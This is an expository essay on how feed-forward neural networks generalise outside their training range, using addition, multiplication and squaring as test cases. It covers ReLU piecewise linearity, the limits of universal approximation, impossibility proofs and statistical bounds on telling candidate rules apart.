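# Generalisation beyond the training range in feed-forward neural networks, with arithmetic as the test case

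## What it means to generalise beyond the training data, and why arithmetic is the test

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Generalisation is how well the fitted function does on inputs that were not among the examples. These new inputs may lie within the range of the examples or outside it. Predicting outside the range is called extrapolation, and networks are usually much worse at it than at predicting within the range.

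Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, test a very simple case. They fit small networks to the rule f(x) = x² using only inputs between −3 and 3, then evaluate them from −6 to 6. The networks match the rule almost exactly inside the fitted interval. At x = 6 the correct value is 36, but the most common kind of network would give about 27, because it continues in roughly a straight line from the edge of its data.

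### What a network computes, and how training sets it

A feed-forward network, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple non-linear function, called the activation function, to each result (Freeborn, 2026, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*). A layer therefore turns x into σ(Wx + b), where W holds the weights, b holds the constants, and σ is the activation function. A unit is one weighted sum together with its activation. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

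The most common activation function is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a unit with weight 2 and constant −1 computes max(0, 2x − 1), so it outputs 5 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 0. Its graph is flat up to x = 0.5 and then rises with slope 2. Adding a few dozen such graphs, each with its kink in a different place, gives a function made of connected straight pieces, called piecewise affine. With enough kinks between −3 and 3, this function can closely approximate a parabola on that interval. Past the last kink, it is a single straight line.

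Other activation functions behave differently at large negative and positive inputs. Tanh levels off at −1 and 1, and the sigmoid at 0 and 1. This behaviour dominates the network's predictions beyond the training data. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) makes this point for engineers who want to predict ten years of ground settlement from two years of readings.

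The weights and constants start out as random numbers, and gradient descent improves them in small steps. The computer measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples, usually by averaging the squared differences. This measure is called the loss. For each weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these steps, often many thousands of times. The procedure never uses the value at x = 6, so the network's output there is a side effect of fitting the weights to the training examples.

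The training range is the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce, which statisticians call the support of the distribution. Here it runs from −3 to 3. The broader term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers any input drawn from a distribution other than the training one. If the training inputs cluster near 0 and the test inputs cluster near 3, the test is out-of-distribution even though every test input lies in the training range.

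Training examples alone don't determine how a function continues outside their range. For example, a function that equals x² between −3 and 3 and 6|x| − 9 everywhere else can't be distinguished from x² by any check inside that range. The pieces meet without a visible join, since at x = 3 both have height 9 and slope 6. But at x = 6 the function gives 27, while x² gives 36. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, observes that there are always infinitely many ways to continue a function from a set of points, and that people narrow them down by asking for smoothness or simplicity, or by starting from a prior, a judgement made in advance about which functions are likely.

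A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one continuation over others that fit equally well. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trace the idea that learning needs such a bias to Mitchell (1980) and to Wolpert's work in the 1990s. Having one is therefore not a flaw in a ReLU network. Its bias is towards straight lines, which would work very well if the rule were 6x − 9.

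### Two definitions of extrapolation

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define extrapolation by the support. Let g be the true rule, f the trained network, 𝒳 the set of all inputs of interest and 𝒟 the support of the training distribution. Choose a test distribution P over the inputs that are in 𝒳 but not in 𝒟, and a loss ℓ that scores each prediction against the truth. The extrapolation error is the average loss under P:

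E over x ~ P of ℓ(f(x), g(x)).

A model extrapolates well if this number is small.

The extrapolation error depends heavily on P. Suppose f(x) = 6x − 9 beyond the training range, as in the opening case, and the loss is the squared difference. The gap between x² and 6x − 9 is (x − 3)². If P spreads its inputs evenly from 3 to 6, the extrapolation error is 16.2, but if it spreads them evenly from 3 to 30, the error for the same network is about 106,000. A claim that a network extrapolates well therefore means little unless we know how far beyond the training range the network was tested.

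The other definition in use is geometric. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their convex combinations, which are weighted averages whose weights are at least zero and add up to one. For points on a line, the hull is the segment from the lowest to the highest. In the plane, it is the polygon formed by stretching a rubber band around the points. On this definition, a prediction is interpolation if the new input falls in the hull of the training examples and extrapolation if it falls outside. According to *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), Courrieu in 1994 was the first to use the hull as the region in which to trust a feed-forward network.

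The hull gives odd results for images. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, checked two standard datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and found every test image outside the hull of the training images. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, extended the point to high-dimensional data in general, starting from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of N earlier ones unless N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100 that threshold is about 11 trillion points, and an image has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, one or more for each pixel.

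Balestriero and colleagues also tested whether images fall inside the hull after a network's hidden layers have turned the pixels into something more orderly. They used a network already trained on photographs, whose last internal layer has 512 dimensions. With 10 of those dimensions picked at random, at least 90 per cent of test images fell inside the hull. With 30, the share was 14 per cent for MNIST, 1 per cent for the large ImageNet collection and nil for CIFAR. They concluded that working networks extrapolate nearly all the time and that, since these networks perform well, extrapolation in this sense is no sign of trouble.

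Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted this geometry but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. If two training points sit at the ends of an arc, the other points on the arc lie off the straight line joining them, and so outside the hull, yet they are between the two points along the arc. Bonnasse-Gahot looked for a similar low-dimensional structure in the last hidden layer of image classifiers, which had 128 units. He trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the 128 numbers through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs them. A middle layer of 8 numbers, sometimes 4, kept enough information for the classifier to work as well as before. In spaces of 2 to 8 dimensions, nearly all test images fell inside the hull of the training images. At 16 dimensions, about half did.

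The more useful result came from the half-and-half case, where distance to the nearest training example predicted whether the classifier would get an image right. Whether the image was inside the hull added little to the prediction, and did not do so reliably.

These measurements do not conflict, because they concern different spaces, and Freeborn's verdict that both accounts are probably right seems fair. However, the hull in pixel space is not a good guide to error. Yousefzadeh had already distinguished moderate extrapolation, which is a little outside the hull but within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation outside that scope. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image lay about 27 per cent of the hull's diameter away from it. In the squaring example, the hull is the segment from −3 to 3, with a diameter of 6, so x = 6 already lies half a diameter outside it and x = 3,000 lies about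 500 diameters outside. Success on images just outside the hull is weak evidence about performance at such distances.

From here on, extrapolation means prediction outside the training range, as Xu and colleagues define it. In arithmetic, the experimenter chooses the training distribution and so knows its support exactly, which is rarely true of photographs. For a single number drawn from an unbroken interval, this definition agrees with the one based on the convex hull. When the two differ, the hull can mislead. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which Marcus (2018) trained a small network on the identity function, f(x) = x, using only even numbers. The network worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. The number 7 is inside the hull because it lies between 6 and 8, but it is outside the training range.

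### Why arithmetic

An unbounded domain is a set of possible inputs with no largest member, such as all whole numbers or all strings of digits. Any training set is finite, so an unbounded domain always contains inputs beyond it. Xu and colleagues start by noting that people can apply arithmetic to arbitrarily large numbers, and ask whether a network can do the same.

Arithmetic tests generalisation more cleanly than most tasks because everyone knows the rule. A line of ordinary code gives the right answer for any input, with no noise and no human judge. The experimenter can therefore test at twice the training range or a million times it, and measure how the error grows in between. With photographs, nobody can write down the rule for "cat", people disagree about borderline cases, and the hull dispute shows that it is hard even to say when a photograph is outside the training range.

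Arithmetic also includes different kinds of rule. Addition is a weighted sum, the one operation that every layer of a network already performs, whereas multiplication is not. Comparing the two helps to show whether a network fails because the numbers are large or because of the kind of rule it has to learn.

Exact answers also bring out a distinction central to Rocha and colleagues' paper, between high accuracy on the training range and exact learning. A network can be highly accurate on its training range while computing the wrong function, and nobody will notice until it is given an input from outside that range. Exact learning means recovering a rule that is right on every input. No finite list of correct answers can establish this, because the network might fail on the next number up. Establishing it requires a proof or an examination of what the weights compute, though a single wrong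 sum is enough to refute it.

### Two ways to write a number

Two common ways to give a network a number such as 407 are magnitude encoding and digit encoding. In magnitude encoding, one input unit receives the value 407, or perhaps 0.407 after scaling. In digit encoding, the network receives the sequence 4, 0, 7, with each digit represented as one of ten symbols.

Whether a number is represented as a magnitude or as digits changes what counts as unfamiliar. Suppose that training covers every number from 0 to 999. As a magnitude, 1,000 is only slightly outside that range, and a network whose output continues sensibly past 999 will be nearly right. As digits, 1,000 uses familiar symbols but has a fourth position that no training example used. Answering correctly on sequences longer than any in training is called length generalisation.

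A feed-forward network has a fixed number of inputs, so longer numbers need spare places that stay empty during training. If an empty place is encoded as 0, the weights attached to that input have no effect on the loss, and plain gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. The same can happen to the weights on the last binary digit if a network is trained only on even numbers, because that digit is always 0. The number 7 is then inside the hull as a magnitude but outside it as a string of binary digits. Browne (2002), in *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons*, found in simulations with the identity function that the representation of the input markedly affected extrapolation.

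Real computers add another limit because they store numbers with finite precision. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, whole numbers are exact up to 16,777,216, but 16,777,217 cannot be represented. A network with magnitude encoding therefore cannot be exact on all whole numbers on a real machine, and theorems about such networks assume unlimited precision. Digit encoding avoids the rounding because each input stays small, though memory still limits the number of digits. Neither limit explains the error of getting 27 for 6 squared.

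### The dispute over the remedy

Reports of the problem go back at least to 1992. In *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, Barnard and Wessels (1992) discussed feed-forward networks that had behaved strangely in a diagnosis task. They blamed a mismatch between technique and application rather than the networks, because some tasks need interpolation and others need extrapolation. In the same year Haley and Soloway published *Extrapolation limitations of multilayer feedforward neural networks*. Xu and colleagues cite both papers for failures on simple polynomials, although the diagnosis task involved classification. By the following summer, someone had asked on Usenet how to be sure that a network trained on cos x between −π and π would still give cos x outside that interval. Armstrong (1993) replied that this was impossible, and that the best one could hope for was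 a constant −1, the value of cos x at both ends of the interval.

The argument today is about whether more training can help. *The Extrapolation Problem*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that it does not solve the problem. Training data fill a bounded region, the interpolation zone. Adding data widens the zone, but the network still fails outside it. *The Extrapolation Problem* accepts that adding data is a practical answer to many problems, but holds that a real solution needs a different algorithm.

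This is hard to fault for a network fitted from scratch to a single function. If the network is trained on squares from −6 to 6 instead, 12 replaces 6.

The first commenter to object appealed to universal approximation, the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Others pointed out that the theorem guarantees nothing outside that region. It also applies equally to every continuous function, so it gives no basis for favouring one continuation over another, which extrapolation requires. The commenter's better argument was that extrapolation is Bayesian. One starts with a good prior over the patterns one is likely to meet, updates it on the data, and generates the continuation from the result. Ord describes extrapolation in the same terms. The commenter argued that a network can carry out all of these steps, and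 can learn the prior from large amounts of varied data before it meets the problem at hand. Priors don't have to come from the architecture either. Convolutional networks have a built-in bias towards relating neighbouring pixels, but transformers, the architecture of current language models, compete with them on images without it.

This reply changes the training data from points on one function to a large stock of functions, and continuing a familiar kind of curve may fall well within that stock. A defender of the post could say that this only widens the zone again, now over functions instead of points, but such widening can matter a good deal in practice.

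In a small experiment, Aguilar and colleagues gave several models the sine curve from −π to π and scored their continuations from π to 3π, measuring the average error as a percentage of the average size of the true values. An ordinary feed-forward network was off by 155.9 per cent. TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on other data, was off by 8.9 per cent with no further training, so the learned prior worked as the commenter said it would. They then supplied points from a polynomial that stays within about 1 per cent of the sine on the same interval but diverges sharply beyond it. TimesFM again continued with something close to a sine, and was off by 99.8 per cent.

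Pretraining can supply a good guess when the new problem resembles the old ones. But a good guess is not enough in arithmetic, because the continuation has to be right for numbers of every size. Rocha and colleagues doubt that current networks can learn such a continuation through training. They think the known repairs work because a person built the right structure into the architecture beforehand, and that a larger network of the same kind only approximates better where it has data. To answer them, the optimists need a case in which training itself produced the exact rule.

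## Proofs about what a fixed network can compute over all numbers

Training can find an exact rule only if some choice of weights computes it. Mathematicians can often prove whether such weights exist without having to train a network. For a network of fixed size that receives numbers as magnitudes, the answer depends on the rule and the activation function. For example, a ReLU network can add every pair of numbers exactly, but no ReLU network, however large, can multiply every pair to within a fixed error.

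### The universal approximation theorem

The universal approximation theorem can seem to contradict this. Its exact statement is as follows. Let σ be a continuous activation function that is not a polynomial. Let K be a closed and bounded region of inputs, which mathematicians call a compact set, and let f be a continuous function on K. Then for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a network with one hidden layer,

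N(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ),

such that |N(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in K.

Cybenko proved a version of the universal approximation theorem for sigmoid-like activations in 1989, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents it as one of the founding results. *Universal Approximation Results for Neural Networks with Non-Polynomial Activation Function* (Neufeld and Schmocker, 2024) credits Funahashi and Hornik's group with independent proofs, and Leshno, Pinkus and others with extending the theorem to non-polynomial activations, which include ReLU.

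The network is chosen after the region and the tolerance, so its size can depend on both. Rocha and colleagues give a lower bound on the error of any function made of n equally wide straight pieces. For x² between −R and R, the bound is R²/(2n²). To stay within 0.01 of x², a ReLU network needs 22 pieces between −3 and 3, and about 21,200 between −3,000 and 3,000. With one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one kink, so the number of units has to grow in proportion to the range, and no finite network is large enough for every range.

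*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the restriction to a bounded region by uniform continuity. On a compact region, a single step size keeps the changes in f small everywhere. No single step size does this for x² on the whole line. Moving from 3 to 3.01 changes the square by 0.06, but moving from 3,000 to 3,000.01 changes it by 60.

One standard proof of the theorem shows why it guarantees nothing outside K. For convenience, the proof in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) first extends f beyond K to a continuous function that is zero outside some larger bounded region, and then approximates that extension. If f is x² on K, the function being approximated returns to zero further out, yet the resulting network still satisfies the theorem.

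*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states the theorem as convergence on compact sets. There is a sequence of networks such that, for any bounded region, all the networks from some point in the sequence onwards are accurate on it. This does not imply that any single network is accurate everywhere. For x², every ReLU network in the sequence is inaccurate somewhere, though for later networks this happens further out.

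### Why a ReLU network has finitely many pieces

A ReLU unit is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit changes state, each layer only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so the network's output is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs.

A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ combinations of states, so it has at most 2ⁿ such formulas. Each formula holds on a region that has flat sides and is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The network's output is therefore piecewise affine with finitely many pieces. Since finitely many regions cover an unbounded space, some of them must be unbounded.

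Adding layers can quickly multiply the number of linear pieces. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x reaches 1. Ten such layers in a row, with 20 units in total, give 1,024 pieces. But all 1,024 lie between 0 and 1, and the output is 0 outside that interval. Rocha and colleagues note that, in general, extra layers pack more dividing lines into a bounded region and leave the outermost pieces unbounded.

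Conversely, for every continuous piecewise affine function there is a ReLU network that computes it exactly. *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2025) builds on this result. The absolute value |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the larger of x and y is y + ReLU(x − y). Both formulas are correct for all numbers, so these networks can compare two magnitudes as easily as they can add them.

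### Addition

Addition needs no hidden layer. An output unit with weights 1 and 1 and constant 0 computes x + y for every pair of numbers. If the network must have a ReLU hidden layer, two units are enough, because x + y = ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y).

With a bounded activation, addition becomes impossible. Suppose that the last hidden layer consists of tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, and that the network's output is a plain weighted sum of them, with weights v₁ to vₙ and constant c. Then the output can never exceed

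M = |c| + |v₁| + … + |vₙ|.

The true sum exceeds M once x and y are both larger than M/2, and the error then grows without limit as x and y increase. The same proof covers the sigmoid.

A tanh network can still add well over a wide range. For example, 1,000·tanh((x + y)/1,000) is off by 0.0003 when the true sum is 10 and by 0.3 when it is 100. When the true sum is 2,000, it gives 964. Replacing 1,000 with a million widens the accurate range, but the network still fails on large enough sums.

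*Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves a stronger result for networks with a single input. However many layers of tanh or sigmoid units such a network has, its output approaches a constant exponentially fast on each side. The paper describes this as the behaviour beyond the border of the training interval. The output does flatten eventually, but how soon depends on the weights, and in the example above it is still climbing steadily at 500.

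### Multiplication

Every ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so it has a steepest slope, L. Moving the input by a distance of 1 changes the output by at most L.

Now suppose that a network f stays within c of the product xy everywhere. Fix x = t, for some positive t. At y = 0 the product is 0, so f(t, 0) is at most c. At y = 1 the product is t, so f(t, 1) is at least t − c. Moving y from 0 to 1 therefore raises the output by at least t − 2c. But it is a move of distance 1, so the rise is at most L. Hence

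t ≤ L + 2c,

and this is false for any larger t. No such network exists.

Multiplying by 0 and by 1 is enough to show the failure. If a network's steepest slope, L, is 100, the network must be off by at least 1 on either 102 × 0 or 102 × 1, and by at least 450 on either 1,000 × 0 or 1,000 × 1. Adding units or layers can raise L, but L stays finite. The argument covers every activation whose slope is limited, including ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers.

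Bournez and colleagues use the same reasoning on a function that equals x when y = 0 and 2x when y = 1. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, also proves that no piecewise linear function multiplies exactly over an unbounded domain. Zhang concludes from such limits that feed-forward networks cannot carry out exact symbolic operations through their weights alone. This conclusion is too broad. Zhang's opening example is that language models get the comparison of 9.9 with 9.11 wrong, but a ReLU network can compare magnitudes exactly, so the theorem does not explain that mistake.

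The proof also doesn't rule out exact answers on a finite set of inputs. For any such set, some ReLU network matches the target perfectly, as Brüel-Gabrielsson (2020) notes in *Universal Function Approximation on Graphs*. A ReLU network can therefore multiply any two whole numbers up to a million without error, but its steepest slope has to be at least a million, and it goes wrong on larger numbers. The same holds when numbers are encoded as digits. A feed-forward network with places for six digits in each number has finitely many possible inputs, and some choice of weights gets them all right, but the network can't take a number with seven digits.

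### Sine waves and even numbers

A straight line outward from the origin can enter each convex region only once. Because there are finitely many regions, the line stays in one region beyond some distance. In that region, the output of a ReLU network along the line is at + b, where t is the distance from the origin and a and b are constants.

A sine wave keeps returning to 1 and to −1. A network that approximated it with an error below 1 everywhere would have to be positive at every peak and negative at every trough. But far enough from zero, a ReLU network's output has the form at + b, which changes sign at most once. So every ReLU network is off by at least 1 somewhere, while a network that always outputs 0 is never off by more than 1.

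No fixed ReLU network that takes a whole number as a single input can tell even from odd at all magnitudes. Let the target be 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. A network with an error below ½ would need an output that crosses ½ between each whole number and the next. But for large enough inputs the output follows a straight line, which crosses ½ at most once. If the inputs are decimal digits instead, the last digit is enough to determine whether a number is even, however long the number is.

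Smooth activations do not help if they straighten out at both ends. Rocha and colleagues use the example of two GELU units, GELU(x) + GELU(−x). Each unit flattens towards zero on one side, but their sum is x·erf(x/√2), where erf rises from −1 to 1, so the sum approaches |x| in both directions. The same reasoning, applied layer by layer, shows that a GELU network of any depth approaches a straight line along every ray.

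### Which functions a network can follow everywhere

van Nuland (2023), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, asks which functions networks can approximate uniformly over the whole space, so that one tolerance holds for every input, however large. He starts from the observation that the usual theorems allow errors that grow exponentially, or worse, with the size of the input.

He first proves that networks with one hidden layer can uniformly approximate every continuous function that vanishes at infinity, such as 1/(1 + x²). Vanishing at infinity means that the function's value approaches 0 as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. The result holds for any continuous activation that is not itself a straight line but approaches one at each end, as ReLU, tanh and GELU do.

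This is surprising with two or more inputs, because a unit computes σ(w·x + b), which is constant along every line at right angles to w. The ridge or step it makes therefore extends forever, and no finite sum of such units vanishes at infinity unless it is zero everywhere. For two inputs, van Nuland's construction places N narrow ridges through the origin at evenly spaced angles, each with a height proportional to 1/N. All of them overlap at the origin, but far away only a small share overlap at any point, so the sum there is small. As N grows, the sum approaches a smooth bump that fades in every direction, and combinations of such bumps can approximate the other continuous functions that vanish at infinity.

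A fixed network cannot compute many ordinary functions over all numbers. Van Nuland gives sin x and eˣ as examples. The exception is a network whose activation is tailored to the function, such as one that uses sine as its activation and so computes sin x with one unit.

Together, his theorem and the straight-line argument imply that ReLU networks with one input can uniformly approximate a continuous function exactly when the function approaches a straight line at each end. If it does, subtracting a ReLU network with the same end lines leaves a function that vanishes at infinity. Conversely, networks that come ever closer to one function everywhere also come ever closer to each other, so their end lines must eventually share a slope, and the function approaches a line with that slope. Networks can therefore uniformly approximate √(1 + x²), but not x², √|x| or log(1 + |x|), although the last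 two grow more slowly than a straight line.

The reciprocal 1/x, for x from 1 upwards, also passes the test. But a uniform tolerance is absolute, so a network that outputs 0 at x = 1,000,000 is off by only 0.000001, well within a tolerance of 0.01, even though its relative error is 100%. A network can therefore approximate the reciprocal uniformly without being able to divide accurately when x is large.

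For bounded activations, van Nuland determines the full class of functions that networks can approximate over all numbers. If networks with two or more hidden layers can approximate two functions, they can also approximate their product. This applies to tanh(x)·tanh(y), in which both factors level off, but not to xy, because neither x nor y is in the class.

### Weaker measures of error

Other theorems also apply to unbounded domains, and some cover multiplication. They get there by counting errors far from the origin for less.

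Error can also be measured by adding it up over the whole space, usually after raising it to some power p. Wang and Qu (2020), in *Approximation capabilities of neural networks on unbounded domains*, show that ReLU networks with two hidden layers can make this total small for every function whose own total is finite. On the plane, networks with one hidden layer of ReLU or sigmoid units can do this only for the zero function. It is the only function with a finite total that they can express, because each unit's output is constant along infinitely long lines. Van Nuland uses these same networks to approximate a bump uniformly, so whether they succeed depends only on how the error is measured.

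This approach is of little use for arithmetic, because x + y and xy have infinite totals, so the theorem does not apply to them. The approach also forces the approximating ReLU network to be exactly 0 beyond some distance, because any nonzero flat piece that continued forever would have an infinite total.

A second approach weights the error by a probability distribution over the inputs. Neufeld and Schmocker's theorem applies to this weighted error if very large inputs are rare enough. For example, if x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, every real number is a possible input, but some ReLU network still brings the average squared error on x² below any given tolerance. The error at x = 100 may be enormous, but inputs that large practically never occur. The extrapolation error of Xu and colleagues is also an average over a chosen distribution. If that distribution is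 fixed in advance and has thin enough tails, some network can make the error as small as one likes, even for multiplication, though the same network would have a large error under some other distribution.

Neufeld and Schmocker also treat weighted spaces, where the error at an input u is divided by (1 + |u|)^γ and the result must be small everywhere. Here |u| is the distance from the origin and γ is a fixed exponent. For the theorem to apply, the divisor must grow faster than the target function. The product xy grows with the square of the distance, so γ = 3 is large enough. With a tolerance of 0.001, the permitted error at a distance of 999 is 0.001 × 1,000³, or one million. The largest product at that distance is about 499,000, so a network that outputs 0 for every input at that distance is within the permitted error.

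### An activation that multiplies

Multiplication becomes easy if a unit can square its weighted sum. The identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

needs two hidden units, one that computes (x + y)² and one that computes (x − y)², with output weights ¼ and −¼. It is exact for all numbers. For 102 × 1 it gives (10,609 − 10,201)/4 = 102. The slope argument no longer applies, because the slope of z² has no limit. Such a network can also add exactly, since x = ((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²)/4.

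The universal approximation theorem does not hold for squaring units, because squaring is a polynomial. A network with one hidden layer of squaring units can compute only a quadratic, however many units it has. The best quadratic approximation to |x| between −1 and 1 is x² + ⅛, which is off by ⅛ at several points, so adding units cannot reduce the maximum error below ⅛. Two ReLU units compute |x| exactly, but squaring units cannot do so even on a small interval around 0.

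Networks with the activation max(0, z)² are universal on bounded regions because the function is not a polynomial. They can also square exactly, since x² = max(0, x)² + max(0, −x)², and four units are enough to multiply two numbers. Experiments are needed to show whether gradient descent finds weights for exact multiplication in units designed to multiply.

Brüel-Gabrielsson states that if some derivative of the activation is zero, as the third derivative of z² is, then no finite network can approximate all continuous functions on unbounded domains. His proof uses a power of x that is too high for the activation to match. This works for one hidden layer, but deeper networks can reach higher powers. Two squaring layers in a row, for example, produce x⁴ exactly. Using the exponential function instead of a power of x makes the proof work at any depth, because a finite network of squaring units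 always computes a polynomial and the exponential outgrows every polynomial.

### One network applied many times

The impossibility proofs assume that the input passes through the network once. Bournez and colleagues instead feed the network's output back in as its next input. They construct a single ReLU network, at most 12 units wide, that can approximate any continuous function f on the cube where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, without changing its weights. The network initially takes a point x in the cube, a description of f, and a tolerance ε. After some number of repetitions T, which depends on f and ε, the output is within ε of f(x) for every x in the cube.

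The method is to make the network imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. The tape's contents have to be encoded in a few real numbers. A ReLU network cannot compute the first binary digit of an ordinary number, because the digit jumps from 0 to 1 at one half and the network's output is continuous. Following work from the 1990s, Bournez and colleagues therefore write each binary 0 as the digit 1 and each binary 1 as the digit 3, in base 4. The string 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. Codes that begin with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and codes that begin with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. No code lies between ½ and ¾, so the output can rise continuously from 0 to 1 there, and ReLU(4z − 2) − ReLU(4z − 3) correctly gives the first binary digit of the string encoded by any code z.

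The hardest step is converting an ordinary x into this code, because the conversion must fail near some values of x. Bournez and colleagues run two conversions, one on x and one on a slightly shifted copy. At least one is always correct, and an error signal suppresses the other when it is wrong.

In this construction the weights contain nothing about f. They act as a general-purpose computer, and the description of f is the program. For an arbitrary continuous function the program is an infinite string of digits packed into one real number, which no physical machine can store.

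For arithmetic, the simulation of a Turing machine matters more than the approximation. Bournez and colleagues show that a ReLU network three units wide can carry out the machine's steps. Turing machines can do long multiplication, so some fixed ReLU network multiplies whole numbers of any length exactly, provided the numbers are written in the base-4 code and the network runs for as many steps as it needs. This is consistent with the slope argument, because repeating a network T times can raise its steepest slope from L to L to the power T, and the network is repeated more times for longer numbers. Bournez and colleagues observe that no fixed number of repetitions is enough for their own example, a function equal to x at y = 0 and 2x at y = 1, once x is unbounded.

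The construction needs unlimited precision. Each binary digit of the input takes up two binary places in the code, and a 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary places. A network that stored the whole input in one such number would therefore be limited to 12 binary digits, or inputs up to 4,095.

### What existence leaves open

An impossibility proof rules out every choice of weights, including any that training might find. If no ReLU network can multiply all numbers, no amount of data or computing time will produce one that does. Existence proofs are much less informative about training. Brüel-Gabrielsson remarks that universal approximation theorems do not establish whether gradient descent can learn a function or whether the result will generalise to unseen data. Bournez and colleagues do not claim to offer practical tools for training. Rocha and colleagues likewise distinguish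 what an architecture can represent from what gradient descent converges to.

Even addition shows the difference, though its exact weights, 1 and 1, are easy to write down by hand. If a network finishes training with a weight of 1.001 on x and 1 on the other input, its error is at most 0.1 for x up to 100, which might pass for success on a test set. At x = 1,000 the error is 1.

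## Proofs about what the data determine and what training selects

Suppose a network meant to learn x + y instead computes 1.001x + y. Both rules may fit the training examples about equally well, in which case no learner could reliably have told them apart. Or the examples may have been good enough to distinguish the rules, but gradient descent still led to the wrong one. There are theorems about both possibilities, and those about the data apply to every learner, not only to neural networks.

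### When the training range cannot separate two rules

Aguilar and colleagues consider a learner that has only two rules to choose from, one of which generated the data. The learner sees n examples drawn from the training distribution, and each answer includes normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The root-mean-square difference between the two rules over the training distribution is at most e, so they may differ by more than e on some inputs.

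Any procedure for naming the true rule has some chance of being right when the first rule is true, and some chance when the second is. Aguilar and colleagues prove that the smaller of these two chances is at most

Φ(√n · e / (2s)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The smaller chance is the one that matters, since a procedure that always names the first rule is right every time the first rule is true.

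The rules x + y and 1.001x + y differ by 0.001x, so with x spread evenly from 0 to 17, e is about 0.01. With 100 examples and s = 0.1, the limit is Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. At x = 1,000,000, the two rules differ by 1,000.

The proof treats the n noiseless answers under each rule as a point in n-dimensional space. The noise scatters the observed answers around one of these two points, equally in every direction. The best procedure picks the rule whose point is nearer to the observed answers, and it is right with probability Φ(S/(2s)), where S is the distance between the two points. Over random draws of the inputs, S² averages at most n·e². The success probability rises more and more slowly as S² increases, so random variation in S² can only lower the average success probability.

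The limit applies to every selection method that uses only data from the training range, including choosing the lowest training loss and cross-validation, which scores each candidate on examples held back from fitting.

But the limit weakens as the number of examples grows. With 10,000 examples instead of 100, the formula gives Φ(5), which is practically 1. When the answers are exact, as they usually are in arithmetic, a single example with x ≠ 0 is enough to tell x + y from 1.001x + y, so the limit is no obstacle. The limit is informative only when √n · e is small compared with s, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their simplest test cases do not meet this condition.

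If e is 0, the formula gives ½ for any number of examples. The function x² and the function that leaves it at x = 3 to follow 6|x| − 9 are such a pair when the training range runs from −3 to 3. Exact answers don't remove the difficulty either. Given the squares of x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, the function

x² + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ)

fits every example perfectly, whatever the value of c. Exact answers separate two rules easily only if the learner already knows that the truth is one of the two.

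Wolpert's similar-sounding "no free lunch" theorems average over all conceivable rules, so they no longer apply under an assumption such as smoothness. The result of Aguilar and colleagues needs only two rules, and both can be smooth.

### Data just past the edge

A few examples from outside the training range can be more informative than many from inside it. Suppose the learner gets n′ examples from a strip just beyond the edge of the range, with the same noise. Aguilar and colleagues show that the best procedure based on these examples is right with probability exactly Φ(√n′ · d / (2s)), where d is again the root-mean-square gap between the rules, here taken over inputs in the strip.

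How much the strip helps depends on how fast the rules separate. Between −1 and 1, the functions x² and x² + 0.045x¹⁰ have an e of about 0.0098, so 100 examples with s = 0.1 again give a limit of about 0.69. Past x = 1, the gap between the functions is always larger than the distance from x = 1. If the gap is at least r times that distance, d is at least r/√3 times the width of the strip. Here r = 1, so ten evenly spaced examples up to x = 1.5 have a d of at least 0.29 and identify the right rule with a probability above 0.9999.

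The strip is much less useful for x + y and 1.001x + y. A hundred examples with x spread from 17 to 20 give a probability of about 0.82, compared with 0.69 inside the range. A hundred examples near x = 100 would almost settle the question, but they are well beyond the edge of the range.

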